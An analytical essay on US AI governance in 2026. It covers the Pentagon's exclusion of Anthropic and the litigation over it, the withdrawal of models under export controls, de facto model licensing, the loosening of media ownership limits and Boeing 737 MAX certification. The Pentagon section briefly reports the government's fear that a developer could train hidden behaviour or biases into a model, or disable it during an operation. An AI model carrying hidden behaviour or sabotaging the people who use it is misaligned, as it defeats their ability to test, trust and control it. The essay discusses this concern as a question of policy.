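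The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael argued that the military would be depending on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The technology might contain hidden biases, he wrote, or Anthropic might disable it during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations and had questioned the use of its technology in one. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

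The government later abandoned much of this argument. It did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and has no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other developer's opaque model. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a future model before delivering it. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer also cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

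The concern about sabotage has some basis, since developers do train values into their models and a buyer's tests could miss a hidden behaviour. But the buyer would face the same problem with any developer. The government also had a separate, democratic argument that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. That is a good reason for the government to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic.

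Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department had not explained why milder measures would fail, and its regulations required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary, not from Michael. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban all business with Anthropic.

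In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority based its decision on the verb "manipulate" in that law's definition of a supply chain risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read the word as requiring no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was concerned with deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the department considers unreasonable.

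The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement between the courts. The law in the California case refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and "subvert" fits an open dispute over contract terms much less well than "manipulate" does. The government relied on this kind of distinction when it told the appeals court that the California ruling did not help Anthropic there, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the statutory wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the statute "or the Constitution".

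The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in place, although Anthropic won in California. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

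The dispute led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Even so, Anthropic sued, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court. The employees signed in a personal capacity, and the opinion lists no rival developer among Anthropic's supporters. Rivals also had commercial reasons to stay out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

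Whatever the courts decide, the government used its leverage to remove two safety limits. A developer that wanted to avoid Anthropic's losses would have had to accept fewer restrictions on its model. This is a clear example of how a company that depends on official favour could end up complying with demands to weaken its safety limits.

### Early access and withdrawn models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which also provided for classified tests of models' hacking ability. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order set up a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered. Developers of covered models can then give the government access up to 30 days before release. On paper, they can decline, since the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,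 or permitting". Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In March, Anthropic had waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, so even a fast court might not have ruled before the models were back.

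The legal basis for the order was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export-control bureau has said that technology is not released merely because someone could gain access to it. The bureau could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

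Transformer suspected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic rather than responding to a serious danger. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later counts against that explanation. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the episode as showing that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

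The government was evidently willing to restrict OpenAI, which was on better terms with it than Anthropic was, and this suggests that it was worried about the models themselves. But Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, while OpenAI could plan a limited launch. The difference may reflect favouritism, or only that OpenAI had not yet released its model and had just seen what could happen to one that was already out. Nobody outside the government can tell without knowing the criteria behind the two decisions.

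The administration has kept its criteria secret. It reportedly finished the framework for covered models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that it was still refusing to release details. Like the Center's piece, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the system as licensing in practice.

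Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a delay, the longest delay it may impose, and how a developer can appeal. Without that information, a developer planning a launch cannot know what it has to fix, and it may reasonably conclude that its time is better spent on its relations with officials.

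The most recent case involved only a request. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

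The NSA's request was understandable because early publication could expose systems that nobody had yet repaired. The companies' answer is some evidence that developers do not automatically obey such requests. But Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and both companies need the government's goodwill whenever they release a powerful model. A company in that position may find it hard to treat a security agency's request as optional. The NSA also has two missions, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones. Outsiders cannot tell which mission prompted the request, so they cannot judge whether a pause would have made the public safer.

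### Control and accountability

These cases suggest that the government can control even the largest developers. Despite the companies' wealth, one letter was enough to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market, and OpenAI held back a major release under informal pressure. The cases also support the AI Now Institute's view that control over market entry is more promising than fines, since officials restricted these models within days, which a $1 million penalty could not do.

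However, the government can have power over developers without being able to enforce a safety rule. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither the export-control bureau nor CAISI, the government's testing unit, has a mandate to require AI incident reports or enforce such a requirement. The Commerce Department, which contains both, could get a model withdrawn worldwide but had no rule allowing it to punish the developer for concealing a dangerous test result.

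Critics describe the 2026 cases as control without accountability. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes regulation in principle but shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Hatheway (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review designed with the companies and without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. Both dangers are plausible under an unpublished framework, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a model had met the standard or its developer had connections in the White House.

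The administration's defenders could reply that voters can judge the president, that some threats are secret, and that companies find ways around published rules. Export controls on AI chips, whose technical limits are public, support the last point. After the Commerce Department introduced such limits in 2022, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China that fell just below them, and the department tightened the limits a year later. On 16 November 2026 it issued another rule to close a loophole. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes this rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. An official with discretion, by contrast, can act against a dangerous product before any rule covers it.

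But the November action also shows that the department can publish a standard quickly. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the department has considered public comments. Every chip company can read the rule, and a court can compare the department's later decisions with it. Nobody could make that comparison with the letter to Anthropic, because it set no standard that applied to other developers. Judicial review is also weaker where judges defer heavily to claims of national security, as the majority did in the supply chain case.

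Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June essay that the government should be able to block the release of models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the classified benchmark in the June order could become a foundation for mandatory review, because a licensing system needs some way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

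The two readings are compatible. The government can control the largest developers, but this control does not yet make them accountable for safety. Publishing the framework's criteria would help change that, because outsiders could check whether the decisions about Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 followed the same standard, and developers could challenge later decisions that did not.

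## Media ownership limits and the exposure of corporate failures

Journalists can expose a dangerous AI product without a regulator's legal powers or the developer's consent. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and a senator opened an investigation the day after the report. A month later the Federal Trade Commission sent Meta and six other companies questions about companion chatbots. The commission may already have been planning this, but the story made it much harder for officials to ignore the problem.

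News reporting can therefore make it more likely that breaches are detected and that officials act on them. Consolidation may leave fewer reporters looking for breaches, and an owner who needs a favour from the government, or has a fortune invested in AI, may not want to publish what those reporters find. For these reasons, critics of media consolidation see the recent loosening of American ownership limits as a threat to corporate accountability. The effect on AI safety rules depends largely on whether the limits apply to the outlets that expose AI failures.

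### The national audience cap

The United States has limited how many television stations one company may own since the 1940s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished a maximum of 12 stations per owner and raised the share of the country's households that one owner's stations could reach from 25% to 35%. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, tried to raise this cap to 45% in 2003, but Congress set it at 39% early the next year. The 39% cap let Viacom and News Corporation, whose stations already reached more than 35% of households, keep stations they would otherwise have had to sell.

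When the FCC applies the cap, it counts a station as reaching every household in its market, whether or not anyone there watches it. It counts only half of those households if the station broadcasts on ultra-high frequencies, because these signals were once harder to receive. Digital broadcasting had removed that disadvantage by 2009, but the discount remains. Nexstar, the country's largest owner of local stations, could therefore say that it reached 70% of households while a 39% cap was in force.

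On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted two to one to repeal the cap on TV broadcasters' market share. It will now review each proposed purchase of stations separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters’ market share cap* (2026). Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, argues that the agency could repeal the cap because it was the agency's own rule. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the repeal and argues that only Congress can change the cap.

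In the 2004 law, Congress ordered the FCC to change the number in the FCC's own rule, rather than directly prohibiting anyone from owning too many stations. This supports Carr. But Congress also exempted the cap from the FCC's regular reviews of its ownership rules and gave any owner that exceeded 39% two years to comply. It would have been odd for Congress to take these steps to reject 45% if the FCC could later choose 100%. Gomez has the better argument about what Congress wanted, but a court that focuses on the text could still side with Carr.

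Opponents have challenged the repeal in two federal appeals courts. Unions and nonprofits, including journalists' and screenwriters' unions, asked the Ninth Circuit in late November to suspend the repeal while their case continues, according to Butts (2026) in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. Two trade groups for cable and other pay-TV companies filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit, according to Jacobson (2026) in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*. These companies have a commercial motive, since they pay to carry local stations' programmes and a larger station owner can charge them more. Jacobson (2026) reports in *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview* that the FCC plans to vote on its radio limits on 17 December.

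### Nexstar, Tegna and two percentages

The FCC made an exception to the cap before repealing it. On 19 March 2026 its Media Bureau, a staff office, approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another large station owner, without a vote of the full commission. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee objected to this procedure, according to the FCC's *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026), a statement from Gomez's office.

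Gomez's office warned that the combined company would reach more than 80% of American television households. In its approval notice, the FCC (2026) instead emphasised that Nexstar would own less than 15% of television stations. Both figures are correct. In a country with ten equally populated markets and ten stations in each, a company that owned one station in eight of the markets would reach 80% of households but own 8% of the stations.

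The real numbers follow the same pattern. The two companies had 265 full-power stations in 132 of the country's 210 television markets, including many of the largest, and Nexstar promised to sell six. The country has more than about 1,725 stations, so the remaining 259 are less than 15% of the total. But that total includes several hundred public or other noncommercial stations, which mostly have small newsrooms or none. Nexstar's share of commercial stations is therefore somewhat higher.

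The 80% figure exaggerates Nexstar's influence because most households it reaches can also watch other companies' stations, but the 15% figure understates it because one company can give instructions to all its stations at once. To assess how well local news can expose wrongdoing, it would be more useful to count the newsrooms in each market that can independently decide to pursue a story. The companies asked to own more than two stations in 23 markets and would own exactly two in another 17. In those 40 markets, a viewer who changes channels may still be watching news from the same owner.

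Gomez's office says that the Nexstar/TEGNA merger received federal clearance and FCC approval, and the sale closed, all on the same day in March. On 17 April, a federal judge in California put the merger on hold with a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs are now the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and 13 states, some with Republican attorneys general and some with Democratic ones. They argue that the merger violates antitrust law. A Ninth Circuit panel heard arguments over the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), and the case is due to go to trial next year unless the parties settle.

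The injunction does not establish that the FCC acted unlawfully in repealing the cap, though Gomez has cited it as a sign that the agency did. An antitrust court decides whether a merger harms competition and does not have to decide who may change the cap. The repeal likewise does not settle whether the merger harms competition, and Nexstar's chief executive, Perry Sook, said that it would not much affect the company's defence.

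### Whether local stations need to be larger

In his case for larger station owners, Carr argues that dozens of newspapers closed while the FCC kept rules written for an earlier media market, and that local television stations now often do the "gumshoe reporting" in their communities. These stations compete for advertising with YouTube and other services that can reach every household in the country. They must also bargain with the national networks that supply much of their programming, and a larger owner can get better terms.

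The economics behind this argument are sound, because an investigation costs about the same whether 50,000 or five million people see it, and a large owner can spread that cost over more viewers. Suppose an investigative team costs $2 million a year (an invented figure). An owner of four stations would need $500,000 from each, while an owner of 250 would need only $8,000. A large owner can also afford the lawyers needed to publish a story about a company that threatens to sue.

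But an owner that could pay for more reporting may prefer to keep the money. In *State of the Net Conference 2026*, a speech given before the approval, Gomez (2026) described a complaint from a viewer in a market where one company runs most of the major stations. The stations shared reporters, crews, anchors and often stories, which left the market with only one or two independent editorial voices. A single complaint cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates a conflict in the case for larger owners, since much of the savings from a merger comes from combining newsrooms.

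Gomez accepts that stations are under real financial pressure and suggests helping struggling ones market by market. That would suit the problem better than a national repeal, because a small-town station losing money has little in common with Nexstar. The FCC obtained commitments on local service from Nexstar, which could preserve some reporting if the agency enforces them, but the agency has championed the company's growth.

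### The Paramount settlement

The national cap applies only to broadcast stations, so it did not prevent the largest news merger of 2026. Paramount, which owns CBS News, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned the cable news channel CNN. The deal cost about $81 billion, or about $111 billion including debt. The DOJ (2026) concluded in June, after an eight-month investigation, that the merger was unlikely to harm competition or consumers. Twelve Democratic state attorneys general sued in July to stop the merger.

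The parties settled on 21 September through a consent decree, so a court can enforce the company's promises. A judge approved the settlement on 30 September, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Judge approves settlement of Paramount-Warner Bros. merger*, and the companies merged on 6 October.

Most of the settlement concerns films and jobs, but it also requires a five-person board to protect CNN and CBS News from interference by their owners and shareholders. Its members must be active or retired journalists with at least ten years' experience, and no more than two may be affiliated with a political party, according to The A.V. Club's *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS*. Katz (2026) points out in *Can Paramount’s CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?* that Paramount's own directors choose all five. Two days after the merger, Paramount had not announced how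 the board would work.

A separate trustee will monitor Paramount's compliance with the settlement, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said the states will go to court if the company breaks it. This makes the board harder to abandon than the voluntary safety pledge that Anthropic revised in February. The states could easily prove that Paramount had never appointed a board, but it would be much harder to prove that the board had failed to protect a story.

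The terms on film production are easier to enforce than those on editorial independence. Paramount must make 30 films a year for two years and then 32 a year for three years. If it falls short, it has to sell the Miramax studio and pay $30 million to union health and retirement funds, according to Fortune's *Paramount agrees invest $1.5 billion in domestic movies and create a board* (2026). A court can count films, but it cannot easily decide whether an editor dropped an investigation because the evidence was thin or because the owner disliked it, and the First Amendment limits how far it may try. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* argues that attorneys general who enforced the board's duties would themselves be interfering in the news, and that their successors might do so with different politics.

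"Worthless" is probably too strong. If experienced journalists on the board said publicly that an executive had killed a story, it would cause Paramount some embarrassment, and that risk might deter crude interference. The board would do much less about subtler interference, because an owner rarely has to kill a story if he can appoint an editor who shares his views or cut an investigative team's budget.

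A similar arrangement at The Wall Street Journal failed its first test. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the newspaper in 2007, it agreed to give a five-member committee an explicit veto over the hiring and firing of the top editors. Within months, Marcus Brauchli, the paper's top editor, resigned under pressure. The committee learned of his resignation too late to prevent it, and its public objection did not keep him in the job.

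Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota wanted Paramount to sell CNN, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted*. A sale would have kept CNN and CBS News under separate owners without requiring a court to judge editorial motives. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said he was still fighting for the sale late on the night before the settlement. Paramount's lawyer Jeffrey Kessler argued that the merger would be good for the economics of journalism and make CNN healthier. But the combined company will owe up to $87 billion, according to NPR's *Paramount makes concessions to salvage $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery deal* (2026), and Tong expects it to look for savings in its newsrooms.

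### News owners with money in AI

Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, bought the company in 2025 with help from the fortune of his father, Larry Ellison. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle and still owns roughly 40% of it. Oracle is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, and it has agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power under a contract reportedly worth $300 billion. A safety rule that delayed OpenAI's models could therefore cost the family far more than CNN earns. NPR also reports that President Trump, whom Larry Ellison advises and supports financially, arranged for Ellison to have a controlling stake in TikTok's American business.

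Other owners of news outlets and platforms also have large interests in AI.

| Outlet or platform | Owner | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News and CNN | The Ellison family, through Paramount | Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI |
| The Washington Post | Jeff Bezos | Amazon, which sells computing power and owns shares in Anthropic |
| Time | Marc and Lynne Benioff | Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses |
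| X | Elon Musk | xAI, which develops the Grok models |

Other investors in Paramount besides the Ellisons have such interests. Funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi are contributing $24 billion to the merger and will hold 38.5% of the non-voting shares, according to Katz. Qatar's fund has also invested in Anthropic, and Saudi Arabia's fund owns an AI company, Humain. Non-voting shareholders cannot elect directors, but Paramount has so much debt that it may need to ask them for money again.

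An outlet can also have an interest in AI even if its owner does not. OpenAI pays News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer to use their journalism, while The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission. The specialist publication Transformer is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from philanthropists who worry about AI risk. That funding is relevant when assessing Transformer's criticism of AI developers, as CNN's connection to Oracle is when assessing its praise of them.

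An interest is only a reason to look for bias, and the best-known disputes under David Ellison have been about politics. He made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News after she had argued that the mainstream press was too reflexively critical of Trump. Several prominent journalists at *60 Minutes*, the network's investigative programme, later lost their jobs. One of them, Scott Pelley, had accused Weiss of "murdering" the programme, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta Says He Worries for CNN’s Future at Paramount*. Ellison says that "corporate stays out of editorial" and that he will keep CNN's chief executive, Mark Thompson. What happened at CBS is the strongest reason to doubt him, but a new editor with different politics could still be willing to investigate OpenAI.

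### What it costs to silence the press

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat modelled when a government can stop the press from reporting its failures. If every outlet has proof of the same scandal and all of them publish, they share the audience. If all but one have agreed to stay silent, the last one has an exclusive and gets the whole audience. The government therefore has to pay each outlet as much as an exclusive would be worth. Buying silence from eight outlets costs eight times the value of an exclusive, even though only one outlet could have one.

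The government also has to deliver the benefit. Cash bribes are risky and have to be hidden, so a dollar's worth of benefit to an owner may cost the government several dollars. Besley and Prat call this the transaction cost. Silence pays if

number of outlets × value of an exclusive × transaction cost < value of the secret

In an example with invented numbers, keeping a secret is worth $100 million to the government, an exclusive is worth $5 million to a media outlet, and transaction costs triple the amount needed to silence each outlet. Silencing eight outlets would cost 8 × $5 million × 3, or $120 million, which is more than the secret is worth, so the story comes out. If mergers reduce the eight outlets to six, silencing them costs $90 million, and the government pays.

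A pending merger reduces the transaction cost because an official who can approve the deal can give the outlet's owner something very valuable without spending public money or making a payment that a prosecutor could trace. Suppose there are still eight outlets, but the owners of three are waiting for merger approval, and the transaction cost for those three falls from 3 to 1. Silencing them costs $15 million and silencing the other five costs $75 million. The total is again $90 million, the same as if two outlets had disappeared. Several pending mergers can therefore weaken the press before any of them closes.

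Two episodes from 2025 fit this part of the model, though neither proves it. While awaiting FCC approval of its sale to David Ellison's Skydance, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. Paramount denied that the settlement was connected to the approval. Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute, quoted in Axios' *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million* (2025), said the company would have won in court. Days before the FCC's vote, Paramount also agreed to hire an ombudsman to investigate complaints of political bias at CBS News, according to Fortune (2025). The FCC then approved the sale but left open a complaint about CBS's news coverage, according to Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*. An open complaint gives officials some leverage even after a merger has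 closed.

The other episode involves Nexstar, which announced the Tegna purchase in August 2025. The next month it took Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show off its ABC stations after Carr criticised Kimmel. Nexstar said it had made the decision without contacting the FCC. That may well be true, but a company that wants a regulator's approval can learn what the regulator would like from his public statements. In her February speech, Gomez described owners in this position as weighing "regulatory risk against editorial independence". Trump later supported the Tegna merger, saying it would "help knock out the Fake News", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How US media consolidation endangers press freedom*.

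The model applies less directly to a developer that wants to hide a dangerous test result. A developer can offer an outlet advertising or a licensing deal, but it cannot approve a merger. For that, it would need help from an official who wanted to protect it, perhaps because the government relied on its AI systems. The model applies more directly if the government has its own secret to hide, for example that it knew about a breach and dropped the case.

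The effect of mergers also depends on whether larger outlets earn more from an exclusive. If an exclusive is worth $5 million to any outlet, six outlets are cheaper to silence than eight. But if an outlet earns more from an exclusive because it already has more viewers, the mergers may change nothing. If the six outlets left after the mergers could together earn the same $40 million as the original eight, silencing them would still cost $120 million. The number of outlets matters most when anyone with a good story can quickly find a large audience, as is roughly the case with online news.

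Counting the outlets is difficult too. CPJ says six corporations control almost all American media, and two of them, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, have since merged. But its list includes Sony, which has no major American news organisation, and leaves out Fox, The New York Times and Reuters. A realistic count of the outlets that could report a story about an AI developer would also include dozens of websites and newsletters.

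Anyone who bribes the media to keep a secret has to silence every outlet, because a single one can publish it. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) examines Peru in the 1990s, where the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of the bribes he paid to judges, politicians and the owners of the main television channels. A typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times larger than one to a politician. Montesinos did not bribe Canal N, a small cable channel with relatively few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, the other channels had to follow, and the government fell within months.

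### What researchers have found

Studies of real news outlets support parts of this account. The 1996 Telecommunications Act provided an early test because raising the audience cap would benefit only some newspaper companies. In *Corporate Ownership and News Bias* (2000), Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman compared newspapers whose parent companies owned television stations with those whose parents did not. The papers whose owners stood to gain covered the higher cap substantially more favourably and gave less attention to its likely harms. The study covers a single law, and the owners may have differed in other ways. It is still the closest existing evidence on how CNN might handle a story about a rule that would hurt Oracle, since it measures how news outlets covered regulation affecting their owners' other businesses.

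Changes of ownership allow a stronger comparison. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) used transcripts from more than 700 stations to study the broadcaster Sinclair's 2017 purchase of a group of local stations. It compared changes at those stations with changes at others in the same markets over the same months, so local events could not explain the difference. The share of coverage devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points at the purchased stations, or roughly a quarter, largely replacing coverage of local politics. Coverage also moved to the right. The audience shrank slightly, which suggests that Sinclair was not simply giving viewers what they wanted.

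Sinclair is known for its conservative politics, so another owner might have changed less. The result still counts against Carr's argument that larger owners will strengthen local reporting. AI safety laws are state laws, and a station that spends less time on state politics is less likely to notice that nobody is enforcing one.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), by James Snyder and David Strömberg, compares congressional districts whose boundaries match newspaper markets well with districts where they match poorly. A paper has little reason to cover a representative whom few of its readers can vote for. Where the boundaries matched poorly, papers wrote less about the local representative and voters knew less about them. Those representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more often, and their districts received less federal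 money. The design is persuasive because the boundaries of newspaper markets don't depend on how hard politicians work. The study suggests that officials put less effort into their jobs when reporters ignore them, which would matter for a state legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing on an AI company.

The most direct evidence on companies comes from *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter. They tracked violations of federal rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety, at facilities owned by listed companies before and after a nearby newspaper closed. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

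The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the severity of violations increased more than their number. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could count only violations that a regulator had found. If newspapers had also been alerting regulators, some violations after the closures would have gone unrecorded. However, the study examines newspaper closures, and a television merger usually leaves the station on the air. A merger might have a similar effect if the station dismissed its investigative reporters, but could have the opposite effect if it hired more.

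### Where AI failures come to light

None of these studies concerns AI, and no study has measured whether media consolidation affects the oversight of AI developers. The known cases suggest that television ownership limits have so far had little effect on whether the public learns of an AI developer's failures. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, Reuters connected OpenAI with the hijacked German website, and Mission Local covered the California hearing that followed. In May 2024 the news website Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and risking the shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days.

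The FCC's cap did not apply to any of these organisations, so its repeal does not open them to new buyers. Anyone may start a newsletter, and a reporter who leaves a consolidated newsroom can keep writing about AI developers for a few thousand subscribers. In Besley and Prat's model, this means there are many potential outlets, and some cannot easily be bought because their writers care more about AI safety than about money. Heese and his colleagues studied places where the local paper might have been the only one with a reporter watching a factory, whereas reporters around the world watch OpenAI.

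These reporters still cannot easily find out what happens inside the company, so they may never learn of a hidden test result. An independent owner would not solve that problem. Media consolidation probably affects the detection of AI breaches much less than confidentiality agreements and weak whistleblower protections do.

Television may matter more after a story has broken. A regulator can learn about a breach from a newsletter, but an elected attorney general is under more pressure to act if millions of voters also hear about it. CNN, CBS News and local stations still reach many people who never read about AI. If they ignored a story that the specialist press had uncovered, officials would be less likely to act, even though the breach had been detected.

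Local stations also cover some AI disputes that the national press misses, such as those over data centres, which residents can see and which affect their electricity bills. If a station's owner cut local coverage, a company could find it easier to break an environmental permit, much as Heese and his colleagues found for other facilities. The cuts would have little effect on whether a developer reported a dangerous model.

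The platforms where many people now find news are a bigger gap in the ownership rules. No audience cap applies to X or TikTok, and both have owners with large interests in AI. Such an owner can keep a story from spreading by having the platform show it to fewer people. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, since they cannot see how the platform would have ranked the story under a different owner.

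Researchers could use the Paramount merger to measure some of these effects. On 6 October 2026, CNN gained an owner with a fortune in AI computing, while its rival MS NOW did not. They could compare how much airtime each channel gave to failures at OpenAI, an Oracle customer, before and after that date, using failures at Google as a check. If CNN's coverage of OpenAI's failures fell but its coverage of Google's did not, and MS NOW's coverage of both stayed the same, Oracle's interests would be a plausible explanation.

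## What aircraft certification and online privacy show

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and has hardly any enforcement record, but aircraft certification and online privacy rules have long ones. In both fields, regulators supervised a few very large companies that understood their own products far better than the regulators did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not learn what it needed to know about Boeing's 737 MAX until people had died. The FTC began investigating Facebook's breaches of an earlier order only after news reports. Ireland's data regulator, which supervises most of the big American platforms for the whole EU, received many complaints but took years to act on them.

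### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify that the design meets safety standards. The FAA does this in the United States, but the manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company sets up a unit whose members examine designs and test results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether they comply. Boeing joined the programme in 2009. It chose, paid and managed the roughly 1,500 members of its unit, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw their work.

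The FAA delegates because an airliner needs thousands of findings of compliance, many of them routine, and the agency has never had enough engineers to make them all. FAA staff are supposed to handle the new and dangerous items themselves. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. These plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft complied.

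### What Boeing left out about the MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

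One sensor was acceptable only because of how Boeing classified the danger. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A "major" failure, which gives the crew extra but manageable work, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight and respond within about four seconds, so it classified the failure as major, which made the requirement 10,000 times less strict.

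Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency.

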